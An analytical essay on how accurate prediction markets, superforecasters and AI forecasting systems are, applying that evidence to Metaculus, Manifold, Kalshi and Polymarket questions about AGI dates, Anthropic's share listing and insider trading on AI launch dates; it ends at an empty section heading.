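Markets and forecasting platforms are difficult to compare because they attract different people and host different questions. Asterisk's analysis of Kalshi and Polymarket found too little overlap to compare them reliably with Metaculus or Manifold. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people at random.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared a prediction market with polls of forecasters. More than 2,400 volunteers forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence community. Some traded in a market that ranked them by earnings. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and received Brier scores. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market once the researchers gave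 more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and pushed the average away from 50%, an adjustment called extremizing. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.

That last finding is encouraging for platforms such as Metaculus, since a question about AGI in the 2030s is still near its start, but less so for anyone who plans to take a plain average of survey answers. Choosing the weights also required a record of resolved questions, and "long" in this tournament meant months.

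A follow-up, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), compared markets with team forecasts when each drew on either a large ordinary crowd or a small elite one. The small elite crowds were more accurate, while markets and team forecasts were statistically tied. A market price's accuracy may therefore depend mostly on who is trading, and selecting good forecasters can achieve the same result without any trading.

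Skilled forecasters can also make useful predictions further ahead. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This fivefold advantage may not hold at other horizons. The comparison doesn't cover forecasts beyond 300 days, and skill wouldn't extend the horizon on a question where nobody has useful information.

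Simple models can also come close to markets. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues in which prediction markets beat basic statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. The essay argues that these percentages understate the improvement. For sports, moving from the model to the market reduced the error half as much as adding the teams' win–loss records had. Both readings fit the data, and the study is a reason to check whether a market or a panel forecasts AI progress better than extending a trend line does.

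### Whether anyone beats the price

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting, offers evidence on whether skilled forecasters can regularly improve on market prices. If they can, it would make sense to listen to them instead. Half the test's questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The institute calls these "market questions", although some of the sites have no trading. The other half come from databases of things like share prices and conflicts.

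In July 2026 an AI system built by Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The difference could easily be luck, since the institute's test of whether the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The institute says the results fit parity better than outperformance. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts.

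Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It said that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts, those of GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. The company has a commercial interest, but both points affect how to interpret the ranking, and the second suggests that a system could equal the superforecasters mainly by using the market price.

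A blogger writing as Dominus (2026) tested in *The Copier Line* whether 527 sets of forecasts on resolved market questions improved on the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The figure of 442 is somewhat unfair to the entrants. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that entrants saw, but the scores behind the count use the price from ten days later, when forecasts were due. Entrants with internet access could perhaps have looked up the later price, but nobody could match it by copying the price in the prompt. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

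On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, the institute's own baseline models scored about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9.

The two strongest entries were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have since resolved, the superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Dominus calculates that about two entries would appear to beat the market by luck alone, and two did. But other people had singled out both before the analysis, so they weren't simply the best of 527 entries. They probably have a small advantage, though results on more questions could confirm or overturn this. About half the market questions had prices within five cents of 0 or 1, which left little room for improvement.

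A forecaster can be less accurate than the market price and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. The investment firm Bridgewater tested an AI system on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, *AIA Forecaster*, 2025). However, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, finds that general-purpose models added almost no information to the price over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. In the one round for which human forecasts are available, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models.

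The disagreement may come partly from differences between the systems, since Bridgewater's runs its own searches and reconciles several forecasts. It may also come from the test method. Bridgewater mostly used questions whose answers already existed, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that information about the outcome often leaks into such tests. However, Bridgewater checked for leaks and also ran a small live trial, in which its system was competitive with the market.

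Contests in which nobody yet knows the answers avoid that problem, and AI systems are improving in them. *FutureEval Spring Results* found that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of the bots on questions that resolved between January and May 2026. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The questions in these contests resolve within months, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* acknowledges that it is still unknown how far AI forecasters' success extends to less conventional questions. The price of a heavily traded contract that settles soon is hard to improve on as a forecast, but nobody has tested whether this is also true of contracts that settle in ten years.

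### Forecasts of a decade or more

The long-range evidence comes from expert opinion, and much of it concerns politics or military technology. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers some of the longest forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances of events such as countries acquiring nuclear weapons and national borders changing within 5, 10 and 25 years. Because the forecasts were probabilities, the researchers could score them against what happened instead of deciding whether each one was a "hit".

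Specialists forecast more accurately than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster as the horizon lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. The researchers deliberately chose topics that change slowly. Most countries don't acquire nuclear weapons in any given decade, so a forecaster can do well by giving low probabilities. A forecaster who assumed AI would change as slowly would have done badly in recent years.

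Retrospective studies of technology forecasts are closer to the subject, but most of the forecasts they grade gave a date without a probability, so the grader has to decide how close to that date the event must fall. Mullins (2012), in *Retrospective Analysis of Technology Forecasting*, counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the predicted waiting time. Under this rule, an event forecast in 2000 for 2010 could come any time from 2007 to 2013, and one forecast in 2000 for 2030 could come any time from 2021 to 2039. The allowance makes sense for planning, but it makes a given success rate less impressive at long range.

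In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau, Mullins and colleagues (2013) tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate, as were those that used quantitative methods such as extending trends. Expert forecasts had the highest proportion of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. The forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, which counts against the common belief that technology forecasters are nearly always too optimistic.

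In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high, and higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. Assessors who knew the outcome rated how far each forecast had come true. Such assessors may read vague forecasts generously, and their ratings don't account for important technologies that no forecast mentioned.

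Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why. This is little reason to trust forecasts about AGI, because AGI is a threshold and people disagree about where it lies. A forecast that soldiers will carry networked computers, by contrast, can come true gradually, and forecasters can make it by extending a trend in cost or weight.

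### Applying the record to a ten-year AI question

The trading records are too short to contain a ten-year forecast. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data cover less than three and a half years, and Le's Kalshi data cover four and a half. Le's longest category includes everything more than a month from closing, so contracts lasting several years can be only a small part of the data behind that category's slope.

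These records also leave out long-dated contracts that haven't settled yet. A contract with a deadline can settle early only as Yes, so the long-dated contracts that have already settled will include too many that ended in Yes. This makes long shots look like better bets than they were, so distant long shots may have been overpriced by more than the published figures.

If Le's slopes are still applied to a nine-year AGI contract at 30 cents, the probability comes out between 19% and 31%, depending on which subject's slope is used. That range is too narrow. If the contract pays no interest and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a price of 30 cents is compatible with a shared belief anywhere from 0% to 43%, by the same calculation that gave the band in which traders stay out. Le's slopes come from contracts in which forgone interest mattered much less.

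Comparisons between forecasters are easier to apply to long-range forecasts than estimates of the size of pricing errors. Selecting people with good records and weighting their recent forecasts more heavily improved accuracy in a randomised experiment, and this method doesn't require anyone to lock up money for nine years. It assumes that people who forecast well over months also forecast well over a decade, which the experiment didn't test. The technology studies favour extending a measured trend over asking experts when an event will happen. But the trend has to measure something close to the event, which is a hard condition to meet for AGI.

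Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy lasted longer on the topics where specialists already had an advantage at short range. This suggests that AI specialists' record on resolved questions can help us judge their ten-year forecasts before the 2030s. If they have beaten generalists on resolved questions, those forecasts deserve somewhat more weight. Otherwise, their knowledge of the subject is a weak reason to prefer their dates. The pattern comes from a small number of topics in world politics, so it should change the weight we give specialists only modestly.

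## Resolved markets and crowd questions about AI

Many questions about AI settle within months, so researchers can score the forecasts directly. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) scored forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with numeric or date answers. It dates from May 2023, so it does not measure the crowd's accuracy on systems released since then.

### The Metaculus record

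On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. A second forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

Critics had called the crowd's performance close to chance, and Metaculus replied that they had scored only a small subset of the questions. It also simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with good calibration, though 64 questions are too few to establish it. The crowd did better on other subjects. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* gave an overall Brier score of 0.126, and a reader who later repeated the check got 0.092. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder, which is plausible, but it is impossible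 to tell from the scores whether the questions were harder or the forecasters knew less.

Always answering 50% is also an easy benchmark to beat. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, showed this in an earlier analysis, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*. It covered 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date, and used the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203. But only 11 of the 41 developments happened, and giving all of them the same probability, anywhere between 19% and 34%, would have scored at least as well. Nobody knew in advance that about a quarter would happen, but a forecaster who assumed that most such developments don't happen on time could have matched several dozen people thinking about each question separately.

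The crowd had expected about 17 of the 41 developments to happen. If its probabilities had been right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer would have happened only 2.5% of the time. Dillon calls this weak evidence that the crowd tends to expect too much, because a general slowdown in AI would affect many questions at once. The questions were also short, lasting a median of 77 days. Todd's review of more recent forecasts found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, so it would be a mistake to correct today's forecasts for the optimism of several years ago.

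For questions with a numeric answer, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score. A forecast that assigns probabilities across the range of possible answers implies a probability that the answer will be below 10, below 11, and so on. The score is the average of the Brier scores for these probabilities across the question's range. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated every value in the range as equally likely.

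That comparison is also a low bar, since the crowd only has to know roughly where in the range the answer will fall. Dillon also tested whether the crowd judged its own uncertainty correctly. About half of the answers should fall between a forecast's 25th and 75th percentiles, but only 2 of 16 did. If the questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasts would do this badly about once in 500 times. Eight of the answers implied faster or less safe progress than the crowd expected and eight implied the reverse, so the forecasts were too narrow but did not lean in either direction. A co-author of the Metaculus analysis also said in a comment reply that the crowd had been overconfident on the numeric AI questions where it did worst. Extremizing makes overconfidence worse, and the extremized forecast did slightly worse than the plain one on numeric questions, at 0.103.

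The 41 date questions suggest that AI progress was slightly slower than the crowd expected, if it differed at all. The crowd had given seven of them at least an even chance of resolving by the time Dillon looked, including five with at least a 75% chance, but only three of those seven had resolved. According to comments on one of the other four, it perhaps should have resolved too. Across all 41 questions, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median. This doesn't show that AI was moving faster than expected, because the questions where the event came late were still open.

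Some of the surprises had little to do with what AI could do. Bitcoin miners drove up the price of graphics chips, which threw one forecast far off. Some benchmark scores barely rose because nobody seemed to have tried to improve them, and one result met a question's technical requirements but not its condition that the researchers submit the work to a journal. The only two numeric answers inside the crowd's middle range were counts of papers published in a year, which forecasters could estimate by extending a trend. Metaculus's own set included questions about laws, export bans and company funding, and Metaculus warns that a good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

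### Release dates and rankings

The large studies of real-money markets, such as Le's, don't report results for AI contracts separately, but individual contracts do show which kinds of knowledge help traders profit.

Contracts on release dates draw some of the largest sums. In 2025 Polymarket users could bet on when Google would release its Gemini 3.0 model, with a separate contract for each deadline. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trading data, lists $200,000 of trading in *Will Gemini 3.0 be released by August 31?* and $6 million, from 3,568 traders, in *Will Gemini 3.0 be released by November 30?*. The contract for 15 November drew another $5 million.

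For the release to count, Google had to make the model available to the general public. An open beta qualified, but a private test did not, and neither would a product labelled Gemini 2.5, however capable it was. A trader could therefore win by knowing Google's launch plans, without knowing anything about the model's abilities. Someone who correctly predicted a large jump in ability could still lose if Google tested the model for another three weeks or chose a different name.

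Contracts on which company's model will lead a public ranking come closer to measuring ability, but only relative to rivals. If every company's models improved twice as fast, the order might not change, and a trader who had predicted the acceleration would earn nothing from it. A contract on a benchmark score is a better test of the pace of progress, but it requires someone to run the model on the benchmark and publish the score before the deadline, which didn't happen for some of Dillon's questions.

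### Betting on Anthropic's valuation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and several Polymarket contracts settled on the first day's prices. The company had sold the shares at $83. They opened at $111.50 (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

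The table includes the three first-day contracts whose odds appeared that day in two press reports, Duprey's *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%* (2026) and *Anthropic Aktie*, from the German share-news site aktiencheck.de. Journalists tend to write about odds when they are changing, so these contracts may be unusual. All three also depend on the same few hours of trading.

| Contract | Favourite on the day | What happened | Price of that outcome on the day | Volume |
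|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market value at the close | $1.25–1.5 trillion (62%) | About $1.29 trillion | 62% | Over $13 million |
| First share price | $90–100 (38%) | $111.50 | 15% | $50,000–85,000 |
| Closing share price | $100–110 (35%) | Just over $97 | 22% | $50,000–85,000 |

The favourite won in the heavily traded contract and lost in the two thinly traded ones. This is very weak evidence that volume improves accuracy, because all three contracts had one day's trading behind them and outcomes priced at 15% and 22% should happen fairly often.

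The market-value contract was much less accurate a month earlier. Traders then gave a 90% chance that Anthropic would close above $1.5 trillion, and only 8% to the range in which it finished. The 90% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.80, where 1 is the worst possible. The error may be partly explained by talk of a $2 trillion valuation in early October, reported by The Tech Portal, which was well above what the company eventually asked for.

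The contract's definition of market value also mattered. Duprey explains that Polymarket multiplied the closing price by the shares outstanding, which made Anthropic worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The fully diluted value at that price, which includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with options, was about $1.5 trillion. On that measure, the closing price implied a value of about $1.75 trillion. Traders who bet on more than $1.5 trillion would then have been right. The odds alone can't show how many of them misjudged the company and how many misjudged the share count.

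A quoted probability can rest on very little money. By 4 November, a separate Polymarket contract, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, had drawn $319,365 of trading in eleven weeks. Anthropic later raised about $81 billion from the share sale. Trading volume also overstates the amount at risk, because it counts the same dollar again each time someone resells a contract. Polymarket listed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion, but this was the midpoint of a wide gap. Buyers of that outcome had to pay 11.1 cents, while betting against it was equivalent to selling it at 3.2 cents. On the first day of trading, the prices in the closing-price contract added up to $1.06, although exactly one of the outcomes would pay a dollar.

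Prices from earlier in the year were too low. In March 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a contract designed to track Anthropic's eventual value at listing stood at about $550 billion, half of what the company was worth at the offer price eight months later. Polymarket traders gave an 83% chance that its valuation would reach $500 billion during 2026, and they were right. The $550 billion forecast may have been reasonable at the time, since the price of a fast-growing company can double on news that nobody has yet. But within one year the market's expectations were first far too low and then too high, even though the press closely followed the company's funding rounds and revenue.

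Contract prices just before a listing can also be too low or too high. A Polymarket contract that tracked Anthropic's shares was at $104.08 shortly before trading began, about 7% below the first real price. When SpaceX listed in June, its first price was 13% below the last price of the equivalent contract, according to *Anthropic Aktie*.

### Traders with inside information

Staff at AI companies may know launch dates in advance, and some appear to have bet on them. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information to trade on Polymarket and other exchanges, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company said its policies forbid this, but it did not name the employee or describe the trades.

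Other cases rest on suspicious timing. In December 2025 a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. Four of the accounts made more than $13,000 in total, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. Ground News' *OpenAI Fires Employee for Insider Trading on Prediction Markets* describes a larger case, in which 13 new accounts bet $309,486 in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Heavy betting by new accounts just before an announcement is a reason to investigate, but some people will guess a launch date correctly without inside information.

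In the best-documented prosecution, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* (2026). The same account had earlier made over $150,000 by predicting when Google would launch Gemini 3.0, according to the blog post *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*. The charges concern only the search data. In September his lawyers asked the court to dismiss them, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), and the allegations remained unproven.

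Google put the engineer on leave. Polymarket says it flagged his account and helped the authorities, and it has rewritten its trading rules, according to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026). Kalshi fined an employee of the YouTube star MrBeast $20,000, a case covered in Roberts's *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading* (2026). Both exchanges had previously courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets improve the signal, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The federal regulator of these markets has now made insider trading on them an enforcement priority, according to National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks*, which lists product-release dates among the kinds of information that could get employees into trouble.

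An earlier *Mantic Monday* column by Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading can only make prediction markets more accurate, though at the expense of other traders. *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* replies that their losses eventually drive these traders away, which makes the market less accurate.

The mechanism works through market makers, traders who earn money by always offering both to buy and to sell. Suppose public information gives a launch by Friday a 30% chance. One trader in ten knows whether it will happen, and the rest buy or sell at random. Because someone buying a Yes contract may know the launch is coming, and someone selling one may know it isn't, a market maker has to charge 34 cents and can pay only 26 to break even. If outsiders leave until half of the remaining traders are insiders, she has to charge 56 cents and can pay only about 13. Few people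 without inside information would trade at those prices, and until an insider trades, observers can learn little from the quotes about the chance of a launch.

Both effects can occur in the same contract, with vague prices for most of its life and a very accurate one at the end. Thousands of people traded the Gemini contracts, so fear of insiders had evidently not emptied that market by late 2025. The timing of the suspicious bets matters more to anyone using the prices as forecasts, because they came within about a week of the OpenAI releases, when the extra accuracy is least useful. An employee who knows next week's launch date has a large advantage in a contract that settles this month, but a much smaller one in a contract about what AI will be able to do in 2035.

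## What open questions on AGI dates show

Nobody can score the open AGI questions yet, but their rules show what people are forecasting. The oldest questions also have more than five years of forecast revisions, enough to compare with how a good forecaster would change her mind.

### What would count as AGI

Metaculus hosts the two questions with the most forecasters. The easier one, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened in January 2020. The harder one opened that August as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Metaculus has since replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title with "general AI", but people still cite the question's median forecast as the site's AGI date.

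The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* quotes four tests for the harder question. A single system must:

- pass as human for two hours with judges who send it text, images and audio and try to unmask it;
- assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, using suitable robotic hardware;
- average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject;
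- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

Manifold's main series has a separate market for each year and a much looser definition of AGI. *Will we get AGI before 2030?* defines it as a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. According to a moderator's note on *Will we get AGI before 2029?*, the yearly markets follow a separate market on the year AGI arrives. If that market rules out a given year and all earlier ones, the matching yearly market resolves No. Moderators would have to examine the details before resolving a yearly market Yes. A smaller Manifold market, *Will AI be officially recognized as ‘AGI’*, requires both an announcement by a major laboratory and general agreement among independent experts.

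The real-money contracts are about whether a company announces that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces a Kalshi rule under which such a statement from any company, public or private, can settle the contract. A claim of "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" would not be enough. The Information reported in late 2025 that Polymarket and Kalshi had both run contracts on whether OpenAI would make such an announcement.

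| Question | What counts | Deadline or closing date | Forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four easier tests, described below | 1 January 2200 | Median 3 September 2027 (October 2026) | 1,800 |
| Metaculus, general AI | The four tests above | 24 December 2199 | Median 8 November 2030 (October 2026) | 1,900 |
| Manifold, copy of the general AI question | The same four tests | 2100 | Mean 2036 (April 2026) | 23 |
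| Manifold, AGI before 2030 | Any intellectual task a human can do | End of 2029 | 61% (April 2025) | 224 |
| Manifold, officially recognised AGI | A laboratory's announcement and expert agreement | End of 2027 | 12% (May 2026) | 15 |
| Kalshi, any company, from Solflare | An explicit announcement | Ends of 2028, 2029 and 2030 | 64%, 71% and 73% (June 2026) | Real-money traders |
| Kalshi, OpenAI, from Solflare | An announcement | Ends of 2026, 2027 and 2029 | 15%, 26% and 44% (April 2026) | Real-money traders |
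| Polymarket, OpenAI, from The Information | An announcement | End of 2026 | 11–15% (late 2025) | Real-money traders |

The forecasts come from different months, so small differences between them mean little. Some of the large differences come from how the questions are worded. Kalshi traders gave a 26% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of 2027, while Manifold traders gave a 12% chance that any major laboratory would announce it and independent experts would agree. If both figures were right, experts would accept fewer than half of such announcements. Only 15 people had traded in the Manifold market, so this estimate is very rough, but some claims of AGI will probably not convince experts.

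The 64% price for an announcement by any company before 2029 is even weaker evidence about the technology. A start-up that wants attention could settle the contract with a press release, so traders could pay 64 cents even if they believed real AGI was decades away.

Metaculus users also don't expect AGI, as they understand it, to transform the economy immediately. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, with an upper quartile of 11.6%. That would be more than double recent growth, but far below the explosive growth that some economists associate with transformative AI. Only 35 people had answered this question, compared with 1,900 who had forecast the date of AGI.

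### The "weakly general" question, clause by clause

The easier Metaculus question is still open, although it sounds as if today's chatbots should already have met its criteria. Some of those criteria concern how a system is trained and tested, which has little to do with how capable it is.

The first clause requires a system that could win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chatted by text with programs and people and tried to tell them apart. The contest last took place in 2019, so somebody would have to organise a substitute that Metaculus accepts.

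The second clause requires a score of 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. In "the jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", for example, the system has to work out that "it" is the jug. This is probably the easiest clause for current language models.

The third clause requires a 75th-percentile mathematics score on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, using only images of the pages. That is also easy for current models, but the system must have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, where past papers and practice tests are common. On a strict reading, a model that solves research problems in mathematics could fail this clause because its training data included too many SAT exams. To satisfy it, a company would have to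 remove the exams from the training data, which would cost money and bring no commercial benefit.

The fourth clause requires the system to learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and to explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play. The limit on practice makes this a test of how quickly the system learns, and a company that sells office software has little reason to try it.

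Finally, one system has to do all of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) explains that four separate programs stuck together would not qualify. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the system must also be able to explain how it works. In March 2025, a user on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it happening by then because of the game and the requirement for a unified system.

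Several requirements that are easy to meet separately can be hard to meet together. Suppose there is an 80% chance, for each of the four tests, that somebody will run it and a system will pass by a certain date. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one determined laboratory would run all four or none, the chance could be as high as 80%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether anyone wants to settle the question, which better AI makes only somewhat more likely.

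### How the medians have moved

The table shows both medians, starting with the questions' first full year. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from The Decoder, which compared the medians around the release of GPT-4 with those from about a year earlier. The February 2026 value comes from Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, and a reader quoted the September 2026 value in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog.

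| When the crowd made the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2036 | – |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023, around the release of GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | July 2032 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 4 September 2026 | – | February 2033 |
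| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the crowd's median date for general AI moved about 26 years earlier. The date then stayed within a range of about three years, but as time passed, the expected wait fell from about eight and a half years in 2023 to four in October 2026.

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026. This looks strange because Todd found that AI was improving faster than nearly everyone had expected.

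### What a good forecaster's revisions look like

If a forecaster knows that next year she will give a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, she should say 60% now. Her probability for a fixed date should therefore not drift predictably, but her median date for AGI can, even if she is a perfect forecaster.

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The chance that it has not arrived after n years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years, so the median arrival date is always about seven years away. A forecaster who knows this gives a median of 2033 in 2026 and 2034 in 2027, although she has learned only that AGI did not arrive in the meantime.

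Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. At the start of 2026, her probability for AGI by the end of 2035 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A year later it will be 100% if AGI has arrived and 61% if it has not. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61% = 65%, so she expects no change on average. But her probability will fall a little in every year without AGI. Since AGI has not arrived by the standards of these questions, we should expect slowly falling probabilities and later median dates even from good forecasters.

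The same reasoning applies to the crowd's forecast from August 2025. Metaculus then showed a lower quartile of 9 January 2026, a median of 19 April 2027 and an upper quartile of 5 June 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between each date and the next, the crowd gave weakly general AI about a 36% chance of arriving by late July 2026. The question had not resolved by then. Removing that 36% and scaling up the rest of the forecast would have moved the median to about mid-2029, but the crowd's new median was August 2028. The passage of time can therefore explain the whole move, and the crowd moved less than it should have if nothing else had changed.

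Converting the medians into probabilities of arrival by a fixed date makes the forecasts look steadier over time. On the same assumption about the spread between quartiles, the crowd in August 2025 gave weakly general AI a 53% chance of arriving by 3 September 2027. By June 2026, when Metaculus showed a median of 23 June 2028, the chance had fallen to 38%, and by late October it was back at 50%. For general AI by 8 November 2030, the chance was 41% in August 2025, 36% at the end of that October and 50% a year later. The median for general AI moved 27 months in the seven weeks after 4 September 2026 because the distribution is wide, so a modest change in probability moves the median a long way.

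The squares of a forecaster's revisions can also show whether the revisions are too large. If the revisions are unpredictable, their squares add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question resolves, where p is the first probability. The general AI forecast started at 41%, so the total should average 0.24. Its two revisions, of −5 and +14 points, have squares that add up to only 0.02 over 14 months. These figures don't suggest that the crowd overreacts, though the test is lenient because comparing three dates misses any swings in between.

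A simple rule would not have predicted the direction of the changes either. The median date for weakly general AI moved later between 2021 and 2022, much earlier in 2023, later again until July 2026, and then earlier. Someone who bet that each trend would continue would have been wrong at each reversal. But these are only a few snapshots, and daily data could still contain a drift that they miss.

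Some of the old medians have already passed. When the Manifold market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 opened, its creator noted a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025. A later median was January 2026, and *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gave one of 14 April 2026. The Metaculus question was still open in October 2026. These three misses are limited evidence of poor forecasting, because much the same crowd was forecasting the same event each time, and even a well-calibrated median date passes before the event half the time.

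### Other explanations for the later date

Besides the passage of time, the weakly general median may have moved later because forecasters realised that nobody was going to run the tests. That would have moved it later relative to the median for the harder general AI question, whose tests don't limit the number of exams in the training data. The general AI median did move less over almost the same period, shifting only three months, from July to October 2032, between August 2025 and July 2026. However, the passage of time also affects a near date more than a distant one, because more of the probability sits in the months that have just gone by. The comparison is therefore consistent with forecasters reacting to the problem with the criteria, but doesn't prove that they did.

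Around 20 October 2025, the median forecasts on Metaculus were 9 May 2027 for weakly general AI and October 2033 for general AI. By 30 October, the first had moved five months later and the second four months earlier. News about AI's abilities should push both dates in the same direction, so at least one of these changes probably came from something else, such as a new reading of the rules or a few people updating one question and not the other.

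New forecasters could account for some of the delay, but probably not most of it. The question had 1,674 forecasters at the end of August 2025 and about 1,800 in July 2026. If every new forecaster had chosen a very late date and all forecasters counted equally, the midpoint would have moved to about the 54th percentile of the old forecast, which was about six months after the old midpoint. Metaculus does not count all forecasters equally, so the true effect could be larger.

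Some of the crowd may also not take the question very seriously. In October 2025, users could vote on factors that would affect the date. Two of the most popular were a Chinese war with Taiwan, marked as making weakly general AI arrive *earlier*, and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna. A factor about long-term contracts for computing power had no votes.

Old forecasts are a bigger concern. On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile of the forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, so the crowd was giving at least a 25% chance that it had already arrived, even though the question was still open. If we remove the probability before 26 October and scale up the rest, the median moves from September 2027 to late 2028.

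Neglect can't be the full explanation, because the lower quartile was 11 November 2026 in June and must have moved earlier since. Some people evidently changed their forecasts to dates that were close at the time. They may have expected a result within weeks and then forgotten to update. Or they may believe that an existing system already qualifies and that Metaculus will eventually backdate the answer. In the second case, the forecasts make sense, but they concern a decision by the site's administrators more than future progress in AI.

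Some forecasters surely had real doubts about AI progress, but the move can be explained without them. The median for weakly general AI is also a poor measure of such doubts. The general AI question is a better one, though its robotics test could keep it from resolving until long after AI can do most office work.

### Checking forecasts against each other

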